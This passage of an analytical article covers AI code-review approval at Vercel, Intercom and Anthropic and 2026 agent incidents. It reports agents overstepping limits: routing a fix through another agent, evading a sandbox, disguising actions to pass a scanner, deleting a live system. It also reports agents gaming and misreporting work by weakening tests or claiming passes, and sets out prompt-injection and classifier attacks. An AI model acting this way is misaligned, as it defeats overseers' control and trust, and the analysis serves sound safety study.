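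Someone can also try to fool the AI reviewers, for example by adding a code comment with an instruction to approve the change. Several agents could fall for the same comment. Cloudflare strips out text that could make a merge request's description look like part of the reviewer's instructions. That might not stop an instruction in plain English, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence.

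Some bugs escape AI reviewers because the code doesn't contain the information needed to spot them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests in which Claude reviewed code written by its own model family. Claude caught all five ordinary bugs in every run. For bugs that broke business-specific rules, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much of the rule a reader could work out from the code. A panel of four models from three families, tested on five such bugs, showed the same range.

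A human reviewer who didn't know the rule would presumably miss those bugs too. If the tax office requires the shop to round each item rather than the whole order, someone who knows that has to write it down for the reviewer or read the fix themselves.

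## What happened where companies stopped requiring a human reviewer?

Vercel, Intercom and Anthropic have each let AI systems approve some code changes with no human reviewer and published the results. All three say that quality held up or improved. But the figures are the companies' own, and Vercel and Anthropic sell agents of the kind they describe. None of them says it assigned changes at random to human or AI approval, so their comparisons need some care.

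### How Vercel sorts its changes

The most detailed account is Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from April 2026. Vercel hosts websites for other companies. The repository holds Vercel's own marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Previously, a person had to approve every one. Pull requests took an average of 29 hours to go from "ready for review" to merged, yet over half of the approvals came without a comment, and reviewers approved 18% of pull requests in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that most of these changes only needed a check that they worked, and that AI could do it.

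Google's Gemini, a language model, now reads each pull request's diff, title and description and labels the request HIGH or LOW risk. Changes to login, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure should be labeled HIGH, and a person must still approve them. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring (rearranging code without changing what it does) and features that are switched off should be labeled LOW. For those, Vercel's agent submits the approval that branch protection requires.

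The model must first quote from the diff, then give its reasoning and a list of the changes, and give the label last. The order matters because each part of a language model's answer depends on what it has already written. If the label came first, the model could answer LOW because the title says "small fix" and then produce reasons to match. In Vercel's example, the model quotes a line that sets a shade of grey, states that only theme colours change, and then answers LOW.

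Two hard rules override the model. A pull request with 100 or more changed files is always rated HIGH, and a change to any path protected by a code owner always needs a human reviewer. Each assessment costs about 5.4 cents and the weekly bill is about $51, which implies over 900 assessments for about 400 pull requests. The classifier presumably runs again when someone pushes new commits, since otherwise the label might not describe the code that merges.

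Vercel says it tuned the classifier to err toward HIGH, since a false HIGH causes one unnecessary review and a false LOW lets risky code through. The classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, compared with less than half a percent of styling and documentation changes. The remaining 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes are labelled LOW and can merge without human review unless a code owner protects the files.

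By default, the model rates a change LOW if it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. This is fine for borderline changes, but some risks don't show in the diff. If the online shop's tax fix edits the checkout page, the model would probably recognise it as a payment change. If the agent instead edits a general rounding function in a utilities folder, the diff may look like tidying up, because the code that shows the checkout page depends on that function is elsewhere in the repository.

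The rollout had three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled every pull request without affecting anything, and the team spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions until the labels agreed well enough with their judgement. In the second, the agent posted its label and reasoning as a comment, with a link for engineers to report mistakes, and the team added confirmed mistakes to the classifier's tests. The agent's approvals began to count in the third phase.

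Vercel decided beforehand to end the experiment if the revert rate passed 5.1% (three times the usual 1.7%), deployment rollbacks passed 7.2 a week, or the team turned against it. The revert limit was very loose, assuming it applied to the whole repository, as the 1.7% baseline seems to. Unreviewed changes made up 58% of the total. If only their revert rate rose, it would have had to go from under 1% to about 6% to push the overall rate past the limit, so even a tenfold increase might not have triggered it. Vercel also mentions a 1% safety threshold for the unreviewed changes, which is much more useful.

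### What zero reverts can show

During the experiment, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review, and Vercel reverted none of them. It reverted 2 of the 513 that were reviewed, or 0.39%. Vercel correctly concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but with only two reverts in total, the experiment could have detected only a huge difference.

A Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a count like this. For a share p observed in n cases, its ends are

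(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When p is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end reduces to z²/(n + z²). For the 671 unreviewed changes that is 3.84/674.84, or just under 0.6%, which matches Vercel's own figure. For 2 out of 513, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.4%.

The two ranges overlap almost entirely below 0.6%. The true rates might be 0.5% without review and 0.2% with it, in which case review would prevent more than half of the reverts, or they might just as well be reversed. If two reverts were distributed at random among all 1,184 low-risk changes, both would be in the reviewed group about 19% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for or against review.

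A record of zero reverts also doesn't rule out a small but steady number of bad merges. About 232 changes a week (58% of 400 pull requests) now skip review, and a revert rate at the upper bound would mean about 1.3 reverts a week rather than zero. Vercel might well accept that for the time it saves.

Vercel calls the 513 reviewed changes its control group, but engineers chose which low-risk changes to send for review, a flaw that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Engineers presumably ask for review when they are uneasy about a change. If so, the reviewed group contained the harder changes, and its revert rate could be higher even if the reviews were catching bugs. Of those voluntary reviews, 70% had no comments, so the experiment partly compares unreviewed changes with changes that someone approved without comment.

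The 671 unreviewed changes from the experiment may also make the present system look safer than it is. Only 57% of low-risk changes skipped review during the experiment, but 58% of *all* pull requests skip it now, so engineers have probably stopped asking for some of the reviews they used to ask for. Vercel doesn't explain the increase, but if that is the reason, today's unreviewed changes include some of the kind that engineers used to worry about, and the 671 included few of those.

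Reverts also miss defects that nobody notices, as they did in He and colleagues' study, and skipping review leaves one fewer person who might notice them.

The case that Vercel's scheme saved time is stronger. Average merge time fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Reviewers went from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large HIGH-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of HIGH-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Some of that increase may come from the agent's warning comment rather than the lighter workload, because the share of HIGH-risk changes that people rubber-stamped hardly changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

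Rollbacks of the live product fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9, and none came from an automatically approved change. Only one rollback involved an incident, and it followed a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled that change HIGH risk, and a person had approved it. Vercel presents this as a success for the classifier, which seems fair, but the extra attention that reviewers could now give to risky changes didn't prevent the incident.

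### Tricking the classifier

Like any AI reviewer, the classifier is vulnerable to manipulation, and a malicious author can try to make it answer LOW. To limit what such an author could gain, Vercel gives the model no tools and lets it return only two labels, which lead either to an approval or to a warning comment. If the output is invalid, the pull request goes to a human reviewer. The system strips out invisible characters that can hide instructions before passing input to the model. First-time contributors and placeholder accounts never get automatic approval. Vercel runs three simulated attacks every time it deploys the system, which must resist them all.

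Vercel admits that this may not be enough, and cites work by Carlini and colleagues (2025) in which attackers got past 12 published defences 71–100% of the time. It says the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk pull request approved, but an attacker would want a dangerous change labelled LOW, which would also make it look harmless in Vercel's records. The main protections against this are the code-owner rule and the check on authors, and the author check doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a trusted developer's account or agent.

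### Intercom's review agent

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, excludes large changes from AI approval. Its *AI is approving our pull requests*, also from April 2026, describes an agent that divides a review among specialised sub-agents. One checks whether the pull request explains the problem properly, another checks whether the diff matches its description, and others check safety, logic and known bad practices. They also trace how a change affects the rest of the code. In a trial on old pull requests, the agent flagged a one-line edit to some on-screen text. The engineers thought this was a mistake until they found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere.

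The agent won't approve a change that is too big, complex or broad, and tells the engineer to split it up. Intercom doesn't publish the limit. It argues, surely correctly, that small changes are easier to test and roll back, and that the limit encourages engineers to write them. But a coding agent can split a risky redesign into twenty small pull requests in seconds, and each may look harmless to a reviewer who sees only that one.

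Intercom now describes more than 93% of the pull requests in its two main codebases as agent-driven, and its AI system approves over 19% with no human reviewer. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes were fully autonomous, meaning Claude wrote them and the approval system reviewed, approved and shipped them. Intercom does not give a revert rate for those 497 changes.

A pilot of "over 100" pull requests reportedly had no reverts. With zero reverts in 100, the true revert rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.7% (the upper bound of the 95% Wilson interval). Intercom's AI-written server code has an overall revert rate of 0.53%, and at that rate a batch of 100 would have no reverts more often than not. The pilot could therefore have revealed a very high revert rate, but it was too small to detect a modest increase.

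Intercom reverted 0.53% of AI-written server changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. For changes to code that runs in the customer's browser, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom treats this difference between authors as evidence about its automated pipeline, and says its AI reviewer's standards are at least as high as those of human reviewers.

The figures can't support that, because they don't separate changes that an AI approved from changes that a person approved. If 93% of pull requests are agent-driven and 19% get automatic approval, people still approve most of the agents' work, and their review may account for much of the low revert rate. The human-written changes are also an odd comparison group. At a company where agents do nearly everything, people may write code by hand mainly when the agent has failed or there is an emergency. Kraishan's comparison of open-source projects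 found no gap close to tenfold between agents and people.

Intercom also says that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. This result is harder to dismiss because customers notice downtime. But it covers nine months in which the company changed a lot about how it builds software, and Intercom doesn't say how much of that period came after automatic approval began.

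### Anthropic's account, from March to November

In about eight months, Anthropic went from reserving approval for people to selling a tool that can approve pull requests. When it launched Code Review in March 2026, it said the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call", as ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reported. That statement was about the product, and people inside the company were apparently already loosening the rule that a human must approve changes.

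In July, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison that a code owner always manually reviews the most critical changes, but that Claude alone reviews many changes to the product's "outer layers". Getting to this point took more than six months, according to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). At first, humans reviewed everything, and the team dropped human review for particular files once the AI reviewer was catching "100% of the issues there". When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a set of test cases that future versions of the reviewer must pass.

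Dropping human review file by file, based on evidence, is more cautious than it may sound. The 100% figure still warrants some skepticism, because a team can only count the issues that somebody found. It probably means that the human reviewers weren't finding any additional issues.

In August Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, described the company-wide review rules in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. By then Claude was writing about 80% of merged code, and an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that people call from Slack, was merging more than half of all code. Clinton says that Anthropic sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. Some entire codebases strictly require human approval.

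A new AI reviewer at Anthropic starts in shadow mode, posting comments for a person to approve, while the security team tries to sneak malicious changes past it. Once it is trusted to work alone, the system logs each automatic approval with the reasoning behind it, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Neither Vercel nor Intercom mentions sampling, which is the only control described here that can find bad code nobody has complained about. Clinton doesn't say how large the sample is or what the checks have found.

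He also estimates that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. That is a real improvement, because all of those bugs got past the checks in place at the time, but about two thirds would still have got through.

Practice still varied within the company. During two weeks that same month, engineers merged more than 3,000 changes to make claude.ai and the desktop app faster. Claude wrote the changes, people approved every one, and Anthropic says none caused a customer-facing incident or a rollback, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). The team put risky changes behind nearly 200 feature flags, switches that can turn new code on or off without a new release. The project merged more changes without a reported problem than Vercel did, and it kept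 human approval. But this is weak evidence that the approvals helped, just as Vercel's record is weak evidence that removing them did. At more than 300 approvals per working day, they can't all have been careful unless many people shared the work.

### Zero, one or two approvers

In October, Wang and two colleagues described the Claude Code team's process more fully in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). They write that most pull requests should merge with at most one human in the loop, with no rise in reverts or incidents. That human can be the pull request's author, in which case no other person has reviewed the change.

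Claude runs the tests and reviews its own diff before opening the pull request. Then come the required checks, a bug review by several agents and a separate security review, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. A classifier decides how many people must approve. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the article, lists the levels:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
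|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the auto-updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can trigger a request for another reviewer even when the level doesn't require one. The team still requires human approval for ordinary product changes, so its policy is more conservative than Vercel's in at least one respect. Vercel's classifier, for instance, labels refactoring LOW whether or not a flag keeps the new code switched off.

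From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is weak evidence about the effect of removing required review, and Wang and colleagues don't present it as an experiment. The revert share covers every change, including those that one or two people approved. The models and the tests were also improving over the same months. An increase in small, safe changes would also lower the share without making any individual change safer.

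In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every reviewer in this process is Claude, so the agents that vote on each finding may share the same blind spots. He looked at 51 cases where another company's model reviewed his own changes after Claude had, and in 29 of them the second model found a serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out.

His numbers are rough, as he acknowledges. A single pull request accounts for 12 of the 29, some of the bugs arrived in commits made after Claude's review, and Claude judged which findings were real. His setup was also simpler than Anthropic's. Still, Clinton's claim that Anthropic's review agents don't share blind spots because each has a narrow job is hard to believe. The agents are built on the same model, though their different jobs should help.

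More review by agents isn't always better. One pull request at Anthropic went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). The reviewing agent now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink.

In November Anthropic began selling automatic approval to others. Claude Ship, a set of agents in beta, includes one that approves whatever a team's written policy allows. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to start in observe-only mode before requiring the agent's approval for merging. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports Anthropic's warning that the tool may miss bugs and security holes. The policy is a file in the repository, so it needs a human code owner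 for the same reason Bob's merge conditions did.

### Moving tests to after the merge

Most of Anthropic's code is in a monorepo, one large repository shared by the company's projects, but Claude Code has its own repository. Merges to the monorepo rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. Git couldn't keep up, so a team of seven built an in-house system called Scion and replaced Git with it in five months. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, published in October, describes the project.

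Anthropic has moved away from the merge queue, although the Claude Code team still uses one. A merge queue lines up approved changes and tests each one against the latest main branch, so that two changes that work separately can't break the product together. A queue that locks the whole repository for each change can't keep up with 30,000 merges a day, or about one every three seconds. Anthropic therefore concentrates on automated tests after the merge and before deployment, and Claude quickly fixes the conflicts that turn up, according to the Japanese summary in @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*.

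A change can still pass its own tests before it merges, but the combined code is tested only afterward. Until then, the main branch may contain an untested combination, and other agents may already be building on it. The gate before deployment has to catch any problems. Anthropic could build that gate for itself, but many smaller companies have no enforced approval before a release, so the same arrangement could send untested combinations straight to their customers.

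Scion's own developers review what every change to the system is meant to do, but no longer read every line. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* quotes them as saying that Claude writes better code than they do, and that their job was very often to tell it "no", for example when it broke a basic constraint of the system or guarded against problems nobody had. Merge statistics don't capture this kind of review.

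### What each company keeps for people

Suppose the shop's tax fix changes two lines of checkout code. Vercel would require a human reviewer because the change affects payments. Anthropic probably would too, since paddo reports that the Claude Code team always requires one for certain areas, including billing. Intercom's published rules cover the size and complexity of a change but don't exclude any subject from agent approval, so its agents might approve the fix. Whether that was wise would depend on whether the agents' guidance included the tax office's rounding rule.

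The companies also differ on who answers for a change. Intercom has the clearest rule: the engineer who ships a change has to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back, whoever approved it. This rule works less well for the 497 autonomous changes, because it isn't obvious that any engineer was paying attention to them. The Claude Code team's motto is "You land it, you own it", and the author and the engineer on call watch each release. But Willison's interview describes people giving Claude Tag a standing instruction to fix every bug reported in a Slack channel and to tag whoever last worked on that code. The person tagged didn't ask for the fix, and whoever gave the instruction may never see it. Vercel doesn't say in its account who is responsible for a change that its agent approved.

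All three companies measure reverts, but only Vercel gives a separate rate for unreviewed changes. Anthropic also tracks how many people approve each pull request and how long it waits for them. The company uses reverts and incidents to limit how far it cuts human time, which guards against engineers spending more time on repairs than they save on reviewing.

Rates can also hide a growing number of failures. If merges at Anthropic had exactly doubled and the reverted share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before. *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the software company Honeycomb, covers this more openly than most reports. With the help of AI, Honeycomb went from about 30 merges on its busiest weekdays to about 74, and it says incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. Each change was about as safe as before, but its engineers had more than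 twice as many incidents to deal with.

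## What has gone wrong with agents that could merge or publish?

Six incidents that became public in 2026 help explain how agents cause harm, whereas revert rates only count bad merges. In two incidents, a reviewer stopped the agent's change, and in a third, a reviewer let a bad change in. In the other three, the harm doesn't seem to have come through a merge, so requiring approval before merging wouldn't have prevented it. Six cases can't show how common such failures are, and most of the accounts come from the organisations and people involved.

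### Asking another agent to push a fix

When an alert goes off at Anthropic, an agent reads the production logs, looks for the bug, writes a report on what went wrong and sometimes writes a fix. It can't deploy the fix. According to Clinton, its only permissions are to create documents, post in company channels and read production logs.

After a model upgrade, this agent used Slack to ask another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do that. A human review gate caught it, as Anthropic had intended.

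Neither agent seems to have exceeded its own permissions. The incident-response agent could post on Slack, and the coding agent could write code, so anyone checking each agent's permissions separately would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, at the online shop, a customer-service agent with no access to the repository could get the checkout page changed if it can post in a channel where a coding agent takes requests.

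Clinton concludes that a team should limit an agent's access and actions rather than rely on the model's instructions or on beliefs about its capabilities. In the upgrade, for example, the agent's permissions presumably stayed the same and only its behaviour changed, so a team that had watched the old model for months would have had false confidence in the new one.

The case is good evidence for keeping a person somewhere between an agent's request and the live product. It is weaker evidence that reviewers spot faulty code, because Clinton doesn't say whether anything was wrong with the fix. The safeguard also worked only because this change needed a person's approval. The Claude Code team now lets some low-risk changes merge without human approval, so a similar request for one of those changes might not reach a person.

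Anthropic still lets its agents message each other. Clinton says they now do so routinely on Slack, and that the company logs every message and treats the agents as a new type of insider threat.

### Wearing down the reviewer

Anaconda is the program that installs Fedora, a free version of the Linux operating system. In May 2026, an AI agent got a questionable change merged into Anaconda even though a human maintainer had reviewed it and objected.

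*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a report by the Linux news site LWN, describes an agent that seemed to be acting through a Fedora contributor's account. Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's testing, wrote to the project's mailing lists about it on 27 May. The agent had assigned dozens of bug reports to that account and closed others with comments that restated the problem or gave plausible but bad advice. It had also sent pull requests to several other projects, some of which accepted them.

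The agent presented its Anaconda pull request as a fix for a bug that made installation fail. But the patch preserved a setting passed to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and that setting seemed unrelated to the bug. When the maintainer objected, the agent replied with generated justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

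Linuxiac's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* reports that the Anaconda team reverted the account's changes, but two had already gone into version 45.5 of the installer. Fedora also removed the account from its groups so it could no longer reassign or close bugs.

It's still unclear who was running the agent. Someone writing as the contributor told Williamson that his credentials had been compromised. Williamson wasn't sure it was him, because the messages didn't read like the contributor's earlier ones and the GitHub account they gave as his was an hour old. Williamson found nothing that looked outright malicious, but Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team pointed out that an attacker could begin the same way, by getting harmless changes merged until the maintainers trusted the account.

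Requiring human approval did not help here because a human approved the patch. An agent can answer an objection in seconds, but the maintainer has to read and think about each answer, so a long discussion takes far more effort from the maintainer than from the agent. Kolman said the team had spent a lot of time on what first looked like an eager newcomer, whose replies were a bit odd but always plausible. Asking for a test that failed without the patch and passed with it would probably have worked better than more discussion, because a patch unrelated to the bug couldn't have passed such a test honestly.

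A project can also reject an agent's code without first debating its merits. Matplotlib, a widely used charting library, requires a human in the loop for any new code, and that person must be able to show that they understand the change. In February, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun opened a pull request, and a volunteer maintainer closed it under this rule, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

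The rule kept the code out, but the agent then published an article attacking the character of the man who enforced it. He took this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. He didn't know at the time who owned the agent, so it's hard to tell from his account how far a person was directing it.

### Outside text and release credentials

Cline is a coding agent whose command-line version is available from npm, a public registry of software packages. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version there. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, another AI agent. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but the people who installed Cline hadn't asked for it.

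Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), traces the problem to a workflow the company added in December. Whenever someone posted an issue (a bug report or request) on Cline's GitHub page, Claude read and sorted it. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and Claude could run commands on the machine that ran the workflow. A stranger could therefore hide instructions in an issue's title and get Claude to carry them out, an attack known as prompt injection.

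Cline had limited the damage this agent could do to its code by letting it read the repository but not push to it. However, the sorting job shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published nightly releases. Someone who took over the sorting job could leave altered files in the cache for the release job to run, and the release job had access to the publishing credentials.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this to Cline on 1 January. Nobody dealt with the report until he made the problem public on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. The npm page the team used to check its work didn't list the exposed token, so it showed no active tokens. Eight days later, someone used that token to publish the unauthorised version, which stayed up for about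 eight hours.

The agent's part in the theft is less certain than some reports suggest. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an account by the security blog grith.ai that the attacker got the token by putting instructions in an issue title. Rizwan confirms that the weakness existed and that someone misused the token, but he says only that an attacker could have got it this way, and he doesn't describe any logged action by the agent. The figure of about 4,000 downloads also comes from grith.ai.

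Code review before the merge could not have stopped the bad release, because nobody changed Cline's code. The company checked every commit that reached its main branch during the period and found no unauthorised ones. Approval before deployment might not have helped either. GitHub can require a person to approve a job before it gets the publishing credentials, but someone who already has a working token can publish from their own computer without running the job.

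Review might have helped in December, when Cline added the workflow. A reviewer who knew about prompt injection could have objected to the settings in its configuration that let any GitHub user prompt an agent with command-line access. Vercel, by contrast, gives its risk classifier no tools. The link to the release credentials would have been much harder to see, because GitHub makes a repository's cache available to all its workflows, including those whose configuration doesn't mention it.

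Cline has since removed its AI sorting workflows. It now publishes to npm only from a GitHub workflow and keeps no long-lived npm token. After it replaces a credential, it tests that the old one has stopped working.

### Publishing where it was told not to

An agent can do harm just by opening a pull request, if the repository is public and the contents were supposed to stay private. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident like this with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods.

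OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, got around restrictions that should have blocked outside access, and opened a pull request on the public repository. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

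The sandbox, a technical control, was the only barrier to the post. A person who had to approve anything leaving the company's systems would probably have stopped it, since it plainly broke the instruction about Slack. The contest's maintainers reviewed the pull request too late to matter, because anyone could already read it.

OpenAI says earlier models stopped working on the pull request when they couldn't get past the sandbox. The restrictions therefore seemed good enough until a more persistent model tested them, much as Anthropic's limits on its incident-response agent had before an upgrade.

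In another task, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. OpenAI argues that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved. A person answering permission prompts in a coding tool can miss this, because the prompts show one action at a time.

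OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents of this kind. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

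OpenAI doesn't say how many actions the safeguards caught or missed. It also uses a lenient standard for low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on a shared computing system, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

### Acting on the live system

An agent with access to a company's production systems can cause an outage without merging anything. Last Week in AWS, a commentary site about Amazon's cloud business, reports that in December 2025 Amazon's AI coding assistant, Kiro, tore down and replaced part of a live system. This took Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, out of service in mainland China.

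In a reply published in February 2026, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool, with or without AI. That may be true, but an agent can use excessive access much faster than a person, and without the hesitation a person might feel before deleting something live. One of Amazon's remedies was to require peer review for production access. This adds a human check at the point where the failure happened, which a rule about merging would not have done.

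The better-known reports about Amazon came in March, after its shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours. Amazon attributed the outage to a faulty software deployment. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for an engineering meeting, and Ars Technica carried the newspaper's story as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cited the Financial Times's count of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week.

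The claim about senior approval rests on one sentence. The Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that, according to the note, engineers below senior level need a more senior colleague's approval for any AI-assisted change. Other outlets reported this as a new policy. For example, heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* said that experienced staff would have to review AI-assisted changes in future.

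Amazon denied most of this a day or so later. It said that none of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

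The note and the denial could both be accurate if the sentence about sign-off described an existing rule or a proposal that Amazon never adopted. Amazon's public statement might also be more flattering than its internal note. Without the note or more detail from Amazon, the story is poor evidence that a large company tried unreviewed AI changes and went back to human approval.

Review might not have prevented the wiki incident either. A senior colleague could have caught that the page was out of date, but only if the engineer had to show someone the plan before acting on it. Amazon says its systems let one engineering team's error spread further than it should have. Limiting how far a single mistake can spread would address that more directly than adding another approval.

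### Weakening the checks

If a merge requires only passing tests, an agent can get its change through by fixing the code or by weakening the tests. It could delete a test, mark it to be skipped, or change the expected answer to match the code's incorrect output.

There doesn't seem to be a good estimate of how often agents deliberately weaken existing tests in real projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) lists the research on tests in agents' pull requests. Those studies cover whether agents include tests, how they structure them, how much code the tests run, how good the tests are and how often they fail, but not how often agents deliberately weaken them.

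*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found little sign of agents tampering with tests in a controlled experiment. Four coding agents worked through programming tasks totaling 504 steps and edited test files in 445 of them, which is unsurprising because the tasks asked for new tests. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's code passed that agent's tests while failing the original ones. Agents may have more reason to tamper with tests in real projects, where the tests are older and messier.

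An agent can also mislead a team without changing existing tests. In one run of the same experiment, an agent reported that the one test it had written passed, but its code failed all three hidden tests that checked whether it had done the task. A team that relied on the agent's own test would have merged code that didn't work.

AI reviewers can also be persuaded to weaken tests. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated software release in which Claude Opus 5.5 had instructions not to allow changes to the tests. A simulated release owner asked it to approve disabling a test that was holding up the release. Claude refused because that would have left the program with no tests. The release owner then proposed disabling only the failing line. Claude approved this as a much narrower change, and the release owner merged it.

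The failure was mild, because the line was faulty and the change would have done no harm, and it occurred in a single run of a simulation. But Claude's instructions made no exception for small changes. A branch rule against editing test files would have blocked both requests, however reasonable they sounded.

Agents may remove working code as well as tests. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked three Claude models to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in all 25, and Fable 5.1 in 20. In its other five runs, Fable 5.1 deleted the feature altogether. When the agents worked with an external checker that reported nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs. A checker that only looks for broken rules might pass a change that deletes the feature, since deleted code can't break any. Catching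 the deletion would require a separate check or a person who noticed that the feature was gone.

Tests often check little of an agent's work even when nobody has weakened them. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from the AIDev collection. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' new tests raised coverage in only 35.9% of the Java ones and 22.5% of the Python ones. Coverage also overstates how much the tests check, since a test can run a line without checking that its result is right.

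Agents' tests may also rely too much on mocks, stand-ins that replace part of the real system during a test. If the shop's tax test uses a mock that always supplies the correct tax rate, the test will keep passing even if the real service starts sending rates in a different format and breaks the checkout page. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks proportionally more often than other contributors, 36% against 28%. Mocks are a normal part of testing, so this isn't evidence of cheating. But some teams are wary of them, and one project the paper cites tells agents never to use them in tests.

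A human reviewer could easily spot some of these problems, such as a deleted test or a new skip marker, in the diff. But automatic approval often exempts test files from human review. Vercel's classifier is supposed to label changes to tests LOW risk, and Bob's merge script accepts them without Erik reading them. A team that approves other changes automatically because their tests pass has good reason to make a person the code owner of the existing tests. Missing tests are harder for a reviewer to notice, because the diff doesn't show which changed lines the tests never ran. A coverage tool can list those lines, and the team can send any change with too many of them to a person.

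## What does a local rollback undo?

A local rollback returns the files or the Git history on one machine to an earlier state. It can undo almost everything an agent has done to the code on that machine, but nothing the agent has already sent elsewhere. If the online shop's agent has already pushed and merged its tax fix, removing the fix from a developer's laptop won't remove it from the shop's main branch.

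### Where a change can exist

An agent's change starts in the working files on disk. The handbook on Git's website warns that people can lose changes at this stage because nobody has committed them yet.

Committing the change adds it to the local Git history, a database of commits that normally sits in a hidden folder alongside the files. A branch is a named pointer to one of these commits, so moving or deleting the branch doesn't immediately delete the commit.

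The remote repository has its own copy of the history and its own branch pointers. The laptop and GitHub each have a branch called main, and the two can point to different commits.

GitHub also keeps records such as pull requests, reviews and test results. It stores them separately from the project's files, and resetting a branch on the laptop doesn't change them.

Suppose main points to commit A, both on the laptop and on GitHub. The agent creates a side branch, edits the checkout page and commits the change as C. It pushes the branch, opens pull request 42 and squash-merges it, which combines the branch's commits into a single new commit, M, on main. M makes the same change as C, but Git treats them as different commits, so removing C wouldn't remove M. GitHub creates M on its own servers, so the laptop doesn't have it yet.

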